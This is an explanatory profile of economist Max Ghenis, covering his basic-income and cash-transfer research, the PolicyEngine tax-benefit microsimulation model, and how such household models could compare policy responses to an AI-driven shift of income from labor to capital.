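# Max Ghenis on AI, jobs and the case for basic income and cash transfers

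## Who Max Ghenis is and how he came to model basic income

Max Ghenis is an economist and data scientist who writes about cash payments to households and builds software that calculates how taxes and benefits affect family incomes. He worked at Google from 2010 to 2018, founded the UBI Center, a think tank on universal basic income, in 2019, and completed a master's degree in data, economics and development policy at MIT in 2020. He is chief executive of PolicyEngine, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2021 with Nikhil Woodruff, a UK-based programmer. Ghenis favors cash as a way to reduce poverty. He also argues that governments and citizens need open models of the tax and benefit system, and that these models could help them prepare for an economy changed by artificial intelligence.

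### The terms of the debate

A cash transfer is money that a government or charity gives to people, such as a state pension or a charity's grant to poor villagers. Universal basic income (UBI) is a cash transfer paid regularly to everyone, regardless of income or work. The best-known recent American proposal came from the entrepreneur Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult. His campaign page, *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, described it as having "no strings attached".

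A negative income tax pays people with low incomes an amount that shrinks as their income rises. Suppose someone with no earnings gets $10,000 a year, and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $4,000 then gets $8,000, and the payment reaches zero at $20,000 of earnings. Hartley and Garfinkel (2020), in *Comparing Recent Income Maintenance Proposals*, classified a bill by Representative Rashida Tlaib as a negative income tax and compared it with Yang's UBI and with a child allowance, which pays families for each child.

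The two designs can leave people with the same money. If a government pays everyone $10,000 and taxes earnings at 50 percent, the person who earns $4,000 pays $2,000 in tax and again ends up with $8,000 more than they earned. Under the UBI, the government collects and pays out far more money, but it doesn't have to check anyone's income before it pays.

Labor income is pay for work, such as a nurse's salary. Capital income comes from owning things and includes profits, interest, dividends, rent and capital gains. If the nurse also rents out an apartment, the rent is capital income. The labor share is the share of an economy's total income that workers receive as pay. If a country's income is $100 billion and workers receive $60 billion, the labor share is 60 percent. These terms come up in arguments about AI because software that does people's work could move income from workers to owners.

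### From Google to the UBI Center

At Google, Ghenis co-founded a data science team that studied the company's workforce, and later worked on making YouTube more useful in low- and middle-income countries. In 2012 Google's charitable arm made a grant to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Ghenis says he became involved that same year in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. GiveDirectly became one of the main recipients of his donations.

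Ghenis writes in *The Model and the World*, the introduction to his draft book *Society in Silico*, that he has built microsimulation systems since 2018. Tax-benefit microsimulation applies tax and benefit rules to each household in a large sample and adds up the results. The UBI Center used this method from the start. On its "About" page, it described its mission as open-source research to inform debate on basic income, and complained that most policy analysts kept their code private, so nobody else could reproduce their results or rerun them with different assumptions. The page listed a small team that included Woodruff, then a computer science student at Durham University, along with a math teacher, several undergraduates and a high-school senior.

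The work soon ran into a practical problem, which Ghenis describes in the *PolicyEngine* chapter of Society in Silico. A payment of $1,000 a month can change the tax people owe, their eligibility for other benefits and their reward for working, so it does not raise everyone's monthly income by $1,000. To use invented rates, a parent might pay 12 percent tax on the payment and lose 30 cents of food assistance for each extra dollar of income. Over a year, she would receive $12,000 but pay $1,440 more in tax and lose $3,600 in food assistance. Her gain would be $6,960, which is also the net cost to the government. A neighbor who pays the same tax rate but gets no food assistance would gain $10,560.

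Real basic income plans change many tax and benefit rules at once. Slides by PolicyEngine on a UK Green Party plan list a weekly UBI of £75 for children, £94 for working-age adults and £185 for people of pension age. The same plan would abolish the State Pension, Child Benefit, Council Tax and most means-tested benefits, and bring in a land value tax and a carbon tax of £135 a tonne. Whether a pensioner would gain depends on her present pension and council tax bill, the value of the land under her house and how much fuel she burns.

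Some questions about basic income can be answered with much simpler methods. Widerquist and Rossbach (2026) chose to estimate the cost of a UBI in isolation, without considering how it would fit into existing taxes and benefits. Their estimate gives a general sense of scale, but it can't be used to work out how a specific plan would affect a particular family's budget or the government's.

### Two early studies of Yang's plans

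A critic of the Freedom Dividend brought the UBI Center's figures on the plan to a wider audience. In 2019 Kyle Pomerleau, then chief economist of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, used them in his analysis (Pomerleau, in *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*) and thanked Ghenis for his help. The UBI Center counted about 236 million adult citizens, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would have a gross cost of $2.8 trillion a year.

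The saving on existing benefits was harder to estimate. Yang would have made people choose between the dividend and programs such as food assistance and Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled. Someone with $3,000 a year in those benefits would switch, and the government would save the $3,000. Someone with $15,000 would keep the benefits, and the government would save the $12,000 dividend. The total therefore depends on how much each person already receives. The UBI Center estimated the total at $151 billion a year, or $144 billion if the dividend were $9,000.

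Pomerleau combined these inputs with the Tax Foundation's model of taxes and growth. He tested Yang's plan, which included a 10 percent value-added tax (a tax on consumption that businesses pay at each stage of production), and then looked for a version that would roughly pay for itself.

| Billions of 2019 dollars a year | $12,000 payment, 10% value-added tax | $9,000 payment, 22% value-added tax |
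|---|---|---|
| Cost of the payment | −2,800 | −2,100 |
| New taxes | +1,291 | +2,218 |
| Savings on existing benefits | +151 | +144 |
| Revenue lost to a smaller economy | −124 | −275 |
| Net effect on the budget | −1,482 | −13 |

The new taxes would have covered a little less than half of the dividend. The interaction with existing benefits would have changed the total by only $151 billion, about 5 percent of the gross cost, but it mattered far more to individual recipients. A person who gave up $11,000 in benefits would have gained only $1,000, before paying any of the new taxes.

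Ghenis carried out a fuller study of his own when Yang ran for mayor of New York in 2021. Yang proposed to spend $1 billion a year on the poorest 500,000 adults in the city, an average of $2,000 each, but did not specify the largest payment or how fast it would shrink with income. Ghenis, in *What would Andrew Yang's Basic Income plan have meant for New Yorkers?*, used the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, to find a pair of values that fit both the budget and the number of people. He arrived at a guarantee of 30 percent of the poverty line that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income:

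payment = 0.3 × poverty line − 0.5 × income, and never less than zero.

Income here means income after taxes and other benefits. For a single parent of two in New York, the poverty line was about $28,000. With no income, the family would get $8,400 a year, or $700 a month. With an income of $16,000, it would get $400 a year. Despite its name, the plan is a negative income tax, not a UBI.

Under this formula, the payment reaches zero at 60 percent of the poverty line, so the plan would not have lifted anyone over the line or lowered the poverty rate. Ghenis therefore measured the deep poverty gap, the total amount needed to bring every family up to half the poverty line. The plan would have cut the city's $1.5 billion gap by 60 percent, or about $900 million, which is very well targeted for a program costing $1 billion.

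The drawback was a steep marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar earned that is lost to higher taxes and lower benefits. Ghenis found that many families would face rates of 80 percent or more. A family already losing 60 cents of each extra dollar would also lose half of the remaining 40 cents, for a total of 80 cents. He warned that this would distort decisions about work and marriage, and that means testing would make it hard to reach people as they became eligible. The UBI Center's early models did not capture these distortions well, and its "About" page listed labor responses among the things still to add.

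### How PolicyEngine grew

The UBI Center had only partial tools for studies like these. One open-source model covered US federal income tax but not food assistance or Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and little existed for the states. The UK had no open-source model, so Woodruff wrote one in 2020 and 2021 using OpenFisca, a French government framework for turning tax and benefit law into code. At first only Python programmers could use the model. Ghenis and Woodruff recall in *Make Everyone a Policy Maker* that once it was good enough for UBI, they realized it could analyze any tax or benefit reform. They put it on the web in September 2021 as a UBI Center product, and about six weeks later relaunched it as a separate organization.

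A US version followed in March 2022. It first handled only single households, and the team added estimates for the whole population in July. When PolicyEngine (2023) announced its full US launch the following January, the software covered federal income tax, the income taxes of six states, and several benefit programs in all 50 states. By 2026 PolicyEngine reported, in slides for a National Science Foundation program, that it modeled income tax in every state and more than 100 benefit programs, and it listed 10 Downing Street and Congress's Joint Economic Committee among its users. Its *Child Poverty Impact Dashboard* lets visitors compare reforms across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. A paper on the software, *policyengine* by Ahmadi et al. (2026), was published in the *Journal of Open Source Software* in September after peer review. Ghenis and Woodruff are among its five authors.

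The slides are a pitch to funders, and their long list of users shows little about how heavily each one relies on the tool. They also include a more measured opinion from Jack Landry of the Jain Family Institute, a research organization that studies guaranteed income. He favored custom-built models where accuracy matters most and PolicyEngine for a quick first pass.

### Advocate and modeler

Descriptions of Ghenis differ on whether he is an advocate. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center that has published his work, calls him a "policy advocate" in its biography of him (CGO's *Max Ghenis*) and writes that the UBI Center, a think tank, "advocates for" basic income. His 2021 speaker biography at a programming conference, PyData's *Max Ghenis*, describes the UBI Center as "researching" such policies. In his draft book, Ghenis describes the UBI Center's purpose as "not advocacy,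 but numbers".

The UBI Center said it would produce research to inform debate, but also that it would produce UBI plans and hoped to see basic income "associated with real policy". Ghenis has also campaigned independently. He sat briefly on the board of the US Basic Income Guarantee Network and was a volunteer state coordinator for Citizens' Climate Lobby, which wants a carbon fee whose revenue goes back to households as cash.

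PolicyEngine has a broader purpose. Its mission, according to its code page, is to "compute the impact of public policy for the world", with no mention of basic income, and the draft book presents its nonprofit status as a commitment to "analysis without advocacy". Anyone can use the software to test benefit cuts as easily as increases, and its listed users include the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, as well as basic income groups. Early on, though, the two organizations were hard to tell apart. Woodruff wrote in an article for Durham University that he and Ghenis had presented basic income research to UK parliamentarians on behalf of both, at the invitation of the UBI Lab Network, a group of basic income activists and researchers.

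The early studies are probably better evidence than the biographies. Ghenis's sympathy for basic income certainly shaped his choice of subject, and he closed his New York article by calling cash without a work requirement a step toward an unconditional safety net. But he published the 80 percent marginal tax rates and the unchanged poverty rate alongside the fall in deep poverty, and Pomerleau could use the UBI Center's figures to argue that Yang's plan did not add up.

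Ghenis may also gain a commercial interest in simulation. Under a plan in the 2026 slides, a nonprofit called the Rules Foundation would turn law into code, PolicyEngine would handle research and public tools, and a company called Cosilico would sell access to simulations. Ghenis names himself as Cosilico's founder in his draft book, and the slides project annual revenue of $75 million within five years. The plans formally require partisan neutrality of the Rules Foundation, but not of the other two.

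## His case for cash transfers and where AI enters it

Ghenis made his case for cash in *Mortality, existential risk, and universal basic income*, a chapter he contributed to a book in December 2020. He posted it online on November 30, 2021, partly to promote donations to GiveDirectly and to interest effective altruists in tax and benefit policy. He argues that poverty shortens lives and may also make societies worse at avoiding global catastrophes, and that giving everyone regular cash is a good way to reduce poverty. He includes AI among the possible catastrophes, but job losses play no part in his argument.

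### Evidence that poverty shortens lives

Ghenis calculated that in 2016, life expectancy was about 0.3 years longer in countries where the extreme poverty rate was one percentage point lower, after allowing for average income. This correlation can't show that poverty causes early death, since illness also makes people poor. He therefore relied mainly on studies that compare people who received cash with similar people who did not.

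The largest effect came from a trial in Rwanda that gave randomly chosen households a one-time $500 grant. Child mortality was 70 percent lower among the recipients. Ghenis warned that the numbers were small, with two child deaths in the group that received cash and 13 in a larger comparison group. If two more children had died in the cash group, the reduction would have been about 40 percent.

Programs in Mexico and Brazil provided evidence on a larger scale. Mexico introduced its Progresa payments in some areas before others, and infant mortality was 17 percent lower among rural households that got them early, though deaths in the first month of life did not change significantly. Brazil's Bolsa Família reduced child mortality by between 6 and 17 percent. But both programs attached conditions to the money, such as requiring parents to send their children to school or have them vaccinated.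 Vaccination saves lives on its own, so these results are weaker evidence for the unconditional payments that Ghenis favors.

From 1911, an American program called Mothers' Pensions paid poor mothers 12 to 25 percent of their family's income, usually for about three years. Their sons lived a year longer than the sons of mothers whom officials had first accepted and then turned down. They were also much less likely to be underweight, stayed in school longer and earned 13 percent more as young adults. The researchers attributed most of the extra year of life to the schooling and income. Ghenis noted that recent trials of unconditional cash have found similar early gains. In Kenya, grants of $1,000 raised later earnings by $270, and payments in Malawi and Zambia raised school enrollment by 4 to 19 percentage points.

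Ghenis concluded that poverty "conclusively shortens lives". That is a fair reading of the evidence from poor countries and from the United States a century ago, but the effect is less certain in rich countries today. When advocates of cash aid for Americans cited an estimate of US deaths from poverty, Ghenis himself replied that the underlying study had found only an association and that the causal effect was probably smaller.

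### From poverty to global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. Ghenis took his estimates of these risks from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total at about 1 in 6 over the next century. Ord rated unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, as the largest single risk, at about 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

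Ghenis suggested that poverty makes people less patient, less trusting and less willing to cooperate with other countries, and that this makes it harder for governments to act against distant or shared dangers. He did not claim that poverty could itself end humanity.

The evidence on patience is mixed. Richer people and richer countries tend to be more willing to wait for a larger reward, but patience can also help people become rich. In one study Ghenis cited, differences in what people want, rather than impatience, explained why many Americans spend all their income. Another study found that large gifts of assets helped households in Bangladesh escape lasting poverty, and Ghenis inferred that the gifts had made them more patient. But a family that receives a cow can earn money from the milk without becoming more patient.

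Ghenis found few direct studies of cooperation, so he used views on trade and immigration instead. Americans with high incomes were about 10 percentage points more likely than those with low incomes to see the effects of trade as mostly positive. But in Switzerland, hostility to immigrants was high among both the poorest and the richest. The best evidence on trust came from Finland, which in 2017 randomly chose some unemployed people to receive a basic income. They reported more trust in others and better mental health than people on ordinary unemployment benefits. Both groups were receiving money, so the difference probably came more from the basic income's lack of conditions than from any fall in poverty.

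Reducing poverty could also make climate change worse, because across countries a 1 percent rise in income per person went with a 1.3 percent rise in carbon emissions. Ghenis proposed taxing carbon and returning the money as equal payments to everyone. Most people in the bottom half of the income distribution would receive more than they paid, because they use less carbon than the rich, and the payments could make the tax easier to pass. This link between cash and a global risk is more convincing than the one through patience, because it depends on a specific policy rather than a change in people's character.

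### Could less poverty make AI safer?

In the chapter, Ghenis started from a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell wants AI systems to learn what people prefer instead of pursuing a fixed goal that their designers may have specified badly. Ghenis worried that such systems would learn mostly from commercial data. People with little money buy little, so the systems would know less about what those people want. He accepted that this might be harmless if an AI recognized the gaps in its knowledge, but thought that would be hard to achieve.

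One reader, a strong supporter of UBI, doubted that even a worldwide basic income would do much to reduce the risk from AI. Ghenis suggested two ways it might, both of which he called "somewhat speculative". He thought societies with less poverty would be more patient, trusting and cooperative, and so more cautious about advanced AI. More equal societies would also bring more people into the markets whose transactions train AI, which could make the systems more representative and perhaps more robust.

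The first idea depends on three steps. Cash would have to make people more patient or trusting, those people would have to want more caution about AI, and governments or companies would have to act on their wishes. Ghenis offered partial evidence for the first step and none for the other two. It also matters who gets the money, because a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI, and payments to Kenyan villagers would have little influence on them.

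The second idea suited the shopping and advertising systems of 2020 better than it suits today's chatbots, which learn mainly from text. Poor people are probably underrepresented in that text too, so Ghenis was right to worry about bias. But an AI that learned only from the rich would still have plenty of evidence that people want to stay alive, so better data on the poor could make AI fairer without making a catastrophe any less likely.

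The same reader suggested that fewer people in poverty would mean more talented people available to work on these risks. Ghenis thought this possible but noted that they might go into AI without ever working on making it safe. He also conceded that direct evidence for treating poverty as a long-term risk was "somewhat sparse", while he considered the case for UBI as a remedy for poverty "pretty strong". He seems right to find the poverty argument stronger. The case for cash can rest on how it helps poor people, and the AI argument adds little to it.

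### Cash or aid in kind

Many governments give poor people food, housing or training instead of money. Ghenis cited two trials in Rwanda that compared cash with aid programs of the same value, one for child nutrition and one for job training. He reported that cash did as well or better on nearly every relevant outcome, including child mortality. The figure of a 70 percent fall in child deaths also comes from the nutrition trial, so these two parts of his case use some of the same data.

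He also objected to the restrictions that come with in-kind aid. An American worker couldn't use food stamps to buy a prepared meal near work, and a mother couldn't use her benefit card for imported cheese. Families typically waited nine months for public housing and a year and a half for a rent voucher. Ghenis cited research that found cash transfers do not raise spending on alcohol and tobacco, though officials often defend restrictions by arguing that poor people would waste cash.

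Cash meets the need for food more easily than the need for housing. If a city has too few homes and every poor family gets more money, part of that money will go toward higher rents. In replies to readers, Ghenis favored moving from in-kind aid to cash, with another exception for public health.

### Universal or targeted payments

A targeted payment usually shrinks as the recipient earns more, which affects her like a tax. Suppose a worker pays 25 percent tax and receives a benefit that falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar she earns. She keeps 45 cents of that dollar. People who receive several benefits can lose much more. Ghenis cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that some single parents faced federal marginal tax rates above 80 percent in 2016.

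If the benefit went to everyone and never shrank, the worker would keep 75 cents of each extra dollar. But the government would need more revenue. If it raised the tax rate to 35 percent, she would keep 65 cents, and so would a neighbor who had never qualified for the benefit and used to keep 75. A universal payment therefore spreads the loss of incentive over more people, which helps those who faced the highest rates and hurts those who faced lower ones.

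Ghenis gave more weight to the people targeted programs miss. One in four poor Americans received nothing from any antipoverty program. A study of 42 programs in 25 low- and middle-income countries found that universal or nearly universal ones reached at least 80 percent of the people they were meant for, while means-tested ones often reached half or fewer. Incomes also change faster than officials can track. In Britain, half of single parents had more than a dozen changes of circumstance in a year, and a monthly means-tested program may require them to report each one.

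Ghenis acknowledged that a universal system would need higher taxes, because dividing existing welfare budgets equally among everyone would take money from the poor and increase poverty. At the time, the United States collected 24 percent of its national income in tax, against an average of 34 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He attributed much of the gap to the lack of an American value-added tax. He estimated that Yang's full plan of $1,000 a month would reduce US inequality by 15 percent but would not pay for itself. A fully funded version would have paid $471 a month and reduced inequality by 9 percent.

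### Why he would not send donors' money to Americans

Ghenis wants governments to pay cash benefits, but he doesn't think donors should fund them in the United States. In a later comment to a group that gives cash to Americans, he wrote that he did not expect direct transfers there to come close to the bar set by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programs by how much good they do per dollar. GiveWell has used cash for very poor people abroad as a benchmark, and in 2021 it expected the best opportunities it could find to be no more than five to eight times as cost-effective as cash. GiveDirectly responded that GiveWell was underestimating the value of cash.

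The main reason is how poor the recipients are. A person who lives on $1.90 a day has about $700 a year, so a gift of $1,000 more than doubles their income. The same gift would raise the income of an American with $15,000 a year by about 7 percent. For saving lives, Ghenis preferred health programs even to cash in poor countries, and he cited GiveWell's estimate that malaria prevention could avert a death for less than $4,000.

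He was more interested in campaigns to change American policy. He thought the campaign for a Baltimore ballot measure to give money to new parents might be cost-effective, because reducing infant poverty brings enormous returns and the campaign was lean and easy to expand. But he rated the chances of reform in this field only medium to low, because people don't like taxes.

### What he has written about AI since

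After a conference in San Francisco in February 2025, Ghenis wrote on Bluesky that AI was "transforming society at unprecedented speed" and that PolicyEngine's work felt more urgent as a result. The post did not forecast job losses or call for a basic income. That October, PolicyEngine began a project on AI and inequality. It took a similar position in *AI and Distributional Policy Research* (2025), offering to compare policies under different assumptions about AI rather than predict what AI would do.

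Most of his other Bluesky posts about AI that year were about using it as a tool. In February he tested whether chatbots could calculate the tax credit for a single parent earning $14,200. In May he asked an OpenAI model how the United States might reduce its trade deficit, and the model estimated that access to outside tools would narrow its uncertainty ranges by 20 to 40 percent. By August he was running several AI coding agents at once to turn policies into code for PolicyEngine. PolicyEngine's founders were already looking for ways to use AI in policy analysis at the end of 2022, according to the draft of *Society in Silico*.

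Other supporters of basic income have tied it much more closely to jobs. One example is *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), an article from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international group. Its writer thought that Yang had raised automation too early and that the best case for basic income never depended on the end of work, but now believes that AI is changing the labor market faster than welfare systems can cope with. The article reports that US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026 and blamed AI for 38,579 of them, or 40 percent. These figures cover announced cuts and the employers' own explanations, so they don't show how many jobs AI eliminated or created overall.

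### If wages disappear

In an essay on basic income and automation, Kevin Kohler argues that the usual plans would fail as insurance against mass unemployment. Most would supplement wages, but people who can no longer find work would need their wages replaced. A basic income near the poverty line would prevent starvation, but it could leave former workers as a permanent underclass. Kohler doesn't reject basic income altogether, but he thinks its supporters spend too much time on how to distribute the money and too little on where it would come from.

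His main example is a plan that Swiss voters rejected in 2016. Its supporters proposed 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child, which the government estimated would cost 208 billion francs a year, about 30 percent of national income. Savings on existing benefits would cover 55 billion. Another 128 billion would come from workers, who would give up the first 2,500 francs of their monthly pay in exchange for the basic income, leaving a gap of 25 billion. If all the jobs disappeared, that 128 billion would go too, and the gap would grow to 153 billion, not counting the loss of other wage taxes that fund the rest of the government.

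A targeted payment would have the same problem. Under the $10,000 negative income tax described earlier, someone earning $20,000 gets nothing, but she gets the full amount if she loses her job. Kohler notes that as more people lose work, the cost of such a scheme approaches that of a UBI. One of his readers objected that the targeted version was never really cheaper, since withdrawing a benefit costs workers as much as taxing them. The reader also said that automation would leave society with more wealth to share, and suggested that the public could own land and company shares and pay everyone a dividend from them.

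Kohler's objection barely weakens Ghenis's 2020 argument, which concerns poverty in an economy where most people work. It matters more if supporters of UBI want to use the same plans as protection against AI. The broad taxes Ghenis prefers, such as a value-added tax, would help because people who live on profits and rent also pay them when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that as AI reduces labor's share of income, taxes on labor can raise less relative to the size of the economy, and taxes on consumption become the main way to fund redistribution. Very fast growth could also make the transfers more affordable, as Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues. But the version of Yang's plan that Ghenis found would pay for itself came to $471 a month, at a time when most adults still had wages, and that amount would be a real help to a low-paid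 worker but would not replace her wages.

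## How a household model can test responses to an AI shock

Whether a tax or a payment would protect a family from the effects of AI depends on the family's earnings, assets and existing benefits. PolicyEngine's model calculates this for each household in its sample. To study AI, a researcher would also add an AI shock to the model, meaning an assumed change in jobs, wages, profits or growth caused by AI. The model can then compare policies under that assumption, but it can't predict how large the shock will be.

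### From a survey to a population

The US model starts with the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households. Each surveyed household has a weight, the number of similar households it represents. Ghenis writes in *The Society View*, a chapter of Society in Silico, that a household in rural Wyoming might represent 5,000 others and one in Manhattan 500. If a reform gives $500 a year to a household with a weight of 2,000, that household adds $1 million a year to the estimated cost.

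People leave a lot of income and benefits out of their survey answers. Between 40 and 50 percent of those who receive food assistance don't report it, and older people often omit withdrawals from their retirement accounts. Using official records instead of survey answers lowers the measured poverty rate among older Americans from 9.1 to 6.9 percent. The survey also obscures very high incomes and lacks information on assets. These last two gaps matter most for modeling an AI shock, because they make it hard to identify who would gain if income moved from workers to owners.

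PolicyEngine fills the gaps with tax records and other surveys. It makes two copies of each surveyed household. The first keeps the incomes people reported and adds items the survey lacks, such as capital gains. The second replaces some reported incomes with values based on tax returns. The software picks each value at random from the range it finds among similar people in the other data. For example, a childless 25-year-old who earns $30,000 might get nothing in tips or more than $8,000, with a median of $2,000. Giving everyone the average instead would erase the differences between workers.

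For the tax records, "similar" means similar in age, sex, number of dependents and how people file their taxes, but not in wages. In the first copy, a cleaner and a surgeon of the same age and family type therefore have the same chance of a large capital gain. This is a weakness for studying AI, because the effects of an AI shock depend heavily on whether the people who lose wages also own capital.

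Next, the software adjusts the weights. Suppose two households each have a weight of 1,000, and only the first receives dividends, of $2,000 a year. The sample then contains $2 million in dividends. If tax records show $3 million, the software can raise the first household's weight to 1,500 and cut the second's to 500, which leaves the population unchanged. PolicyEngine does this with about 12,000 households. It copies each one 430 times, assigns the copies to different places and searches for weights that reproduce about 13,000 official totals, such as the income in each tax bracket and the food assistance paid in each state. Even with the right totals for wages and dividends, a model can assign the dividends to the wrong workers.

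Recent attempts to improve the data show how hard it is to get capital income right. In June 2026 PolicyEngine withdrew a new dataset that was 14 to 49 times worse than the old one on wages, interest, dividends, capital gains and retirement income. The team had adopted it after a comparison that scored the old data wrongly. PolicyEngine is now replacing the process described above with Populace, which also adjusts survey data to official totals. On June 17 Ghenis (2026) rolled back a failed Populace release and added checks. Future releases must come within 5 percent of the official totals for federal income tax and Social Security payments. The checks he listed set no limit on errors in dividends or capital gains.

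### From rules to results

PolicyEngine says its US model contains more than 95,000 parameters and more than 5,500 variables. A parameter is a number in the rules, such as a tax rate or an income limit, and a variable is a quantity such as a household's taxable income. The software applies the rules to every household, then applies them again after a user changes a tax or adds a payment. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the reform.

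An AI shock would change the households' incomes before the model applies tax and benefit rules. Existing taxes and benefits would offset part of the loss. Suppose a parent pays 15 percent tax and gets food assistance that falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar she earns. If AI cuts her pay by $1,000, she pays $150 less tax and gets $300 more in assistance, so she loses $550 and the government loses $450.

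A large pay cut could leave some families better off on paper. In *The Household View*, another chapter of Society in Silico, Ghenis describes a New York parent with a disabled child who might have less to spend with a salary of $45,000 than with one of $20,000, because she would lose several benefits at the higher salary. After a pay cut, she would have to apply for those benefits and the agencies would have to approve them. PolicyEngine also warns users that its estimates don't establish eligibility.

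The software reports the cost to the government, the number of people in poverty and the change in inequality. Its poverty measure counts taxes, food assistance and local housing costs. In 2024 the poverty line under this measure was about $39,000 for two adults and two children in a rented home. The software measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Users can also break down gains and losses by income, wealth, age or sex.

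### The project on AI and inequality

PolicyEngine began an AI project in October 2025. The project would start with an AI shock, apply a policy and measure what happens to people's income, consumption and wealth. The policies include the current system, a UBI, a larger safety net, higher taxes on capital and combinations of these. PolicyEngine wants to know how each would affect poverty, inequality and the reward for working, and whether the effects differ between regions and groups of people. It doesn't plan to recommend a particular policy.

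As of February 2026, the project's description contained no results. It listed scenarios, data, computing power and validation as requirements, and invited other organizations to collaborate. The tax and benefit rules were ready, but the researchers still had to decide which workers would lose income, how much they would lose and who would receive it instead.

### An example with three households

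The following illustration does not come from Ghenis or PolicyEngine. Three households have a total income of $300,000. The government taxes labor income at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent. AI then moves a quarter of each household's labor income to the owners of capital, in proportion to the capital income they already receive, while total income stays the same.

| Thousands of dollars | Household A | Household B | Household C | Kept by government |
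|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor income before AI | 20 | 60 | 120 | |
| Capital income before AI | 0 | 5 | 95 | |
| **Net income before AI** | **15** | **49.25** | **170.75** | **65** |
| Labor income after AI | 15 | 45 | 90 | |
| Capital income after AI | 0 | 7.5 | 142.5 | |
| **Net income, same taxes** | **11.25** | **40.13** | **188.63** | **60** |
| **Net income, 35% capital tax and equal payments** | **19.58** | **46.96** | **168.46** | **65** |

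With the same tax rates, revenue falls by $5,000 because $50,000 is now taxed at 15 percent instead of 25 percent. The same mechanism would limit how much the US Treasury gains from rapid AI growth. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), Yale Budget Lab economists estimate that the extra revenue would be about twice as large if labor's share of income didn't fall.

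Suppose the government raises the capital rate to 35 percent. It collects $90,000, keeps the original $65,000 and divides the other $25,000 equally, so each household gets $8,330. The Gini coefficient, which rose from 0.44 to 0.49 after the shock, falls to 0.42.

Household A ends up with more than it had before AI. Households B and C each end up with about $2,290 less, which is nearly 5 percent of B's original net income but only about 1 percent of C's. If the government instead divided the $25,000 between A and B, B would have $51,130, more than it had before AI. PolicyEngine's project is meant to make this kind of comparison with real tax rules and a much larger sample.

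The result depends heavily on who owns the capital. If a survey recorded only half of C's original capital income, the model would give B $4,760 of the income that AI moves to owners, instead of the correct $2,500. B would seem better protected than it is, even if the model's tax rules were accurate.

### When people and markets respond

The example is also a static estimate, so it assumes people and firms don't change their behavior when policy changes. Owners might respond to the 35 percent tax by delaying the sale of assets or moving income abroad. If taxable capital income fell by 10 percent as a result, the payment would shrink from $8,330 to $6,580. Household A would still be better off than before AI, but by a smaller margin.

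In December 2024, PolicyEngine added an option that lets users assume how strongly people change their working hours in response to a policy. This helps with ordinary tax reforms but less with AI, because someone who wants to work more hours may find that no employer needs them. Ghenis raises a similar problem for basic income in *The Uncertainty Gap*, also from Society in Silico. Estimates of how people respond usually come from small changes in tax rates, and a UBI might change people's attitude to work in ways those studies can't show.

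Wages and prices would change too. Richiardi (2020), in *(towards) A Tax-benefit Agent-Based Model*, divides the effects of a tax increase into three stages. The tax first raises revenue. People then work less, which reduces revenue. Finally, labor becomes scarcer, so wages rise and some of the lost revenue returns. He argues that these wider effects matter most when an economy is changing a lot, as it would be in a large AI shock. In the example, a higher capital tax might slow investment in AI, which could protect some wages but reduce growth. AI might also make goods cheaper, so that A's $11,250 would buy more. A household model with fixed wages and prices leaves out these effects unless researchers take the new wages and prices from a separate model of the whole economy.

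### One number or several

PolicyEngine gives single estimates without ranges, which Ghenis calls a problem. If one reform costs $50 billion and another costs $48 billion, but each estimate could be off by $10 billion, nobody can tell which is cheaper. He suggests readers treat an estimate of £12 billion as a best guess that could easily be 20 percent too high or too low.

One remedy is to run the model thousands of times with slightly different assumptions and report the spread of results. Ghenis notes that 10,000 runs would require 10,000 times as much computing. Repeated runs would help with errors in the survey or uncertainty about working hours, but they would help less with AI, since nobody has good evidence on how likely each possible shock is.

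A simpler approach is to show a few scenarios side by side. In the three-household example, suppose AI moves 10 percent of labor income to capital, and the government again sets a 35 percent capital tax and pays out any revenue above $65,000. Household B ends up with $51,730, more than before AI. If AI moves 40 percent, B gets a larger payment but ends up with only $42,180. B breaks even when about 18 percent of labor income moves. Household A stays ahead of its original income until 80 percent has moved. So the policy protects A under a wide range of assumptions, while its effect on B depends on how much labor income moves, which nobody knows. This comparison is more useful to a government than a single estimate, and a household model can produce it without a forecast.

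### Why build open models in advance?

Ghenis's draft book *Society in Silico* argues more broadly for open simulation, meaning models that anyone can inspect, use and challenge. He contrasts this with Rehoboam, a secret machine in the television series *Westworld* whose owner uses it to steer people's lives. *The Thesis*, a short statement at the front of the book, concedes that a perfect model of society is impossible.

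Speed is one reason to build a model early. PolicyEngine already had one when Liz Truss announced tax cuts as UK prime minister in 2022, so within hours it could publish estimates of who would gain. According to Society in Silico, these were the only independent estimates of their kind available during the debate. A working model would also help a government choose between emergency payments during a wave of AI layoffs. But the AI project shows that such a model needs more than ready-made tax rules, and a fast answer based on poor data about capital could mislead people.

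Another reason is public checking, which the UBI Center already wanted when it published its code. When data releases failed in June 2026, for example, the team recorded the errors and corrections in public. But open code doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Ghenis acknowledges this in *The Open Source Revolution*, his chapter in Society in Silico, where he writes that open source let anyone contribute but "didn't mean anyone would". Most voters can't check 95,000 parameters, so they would rely on researchers with different political views to do it.

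### Should AI do the calculations?

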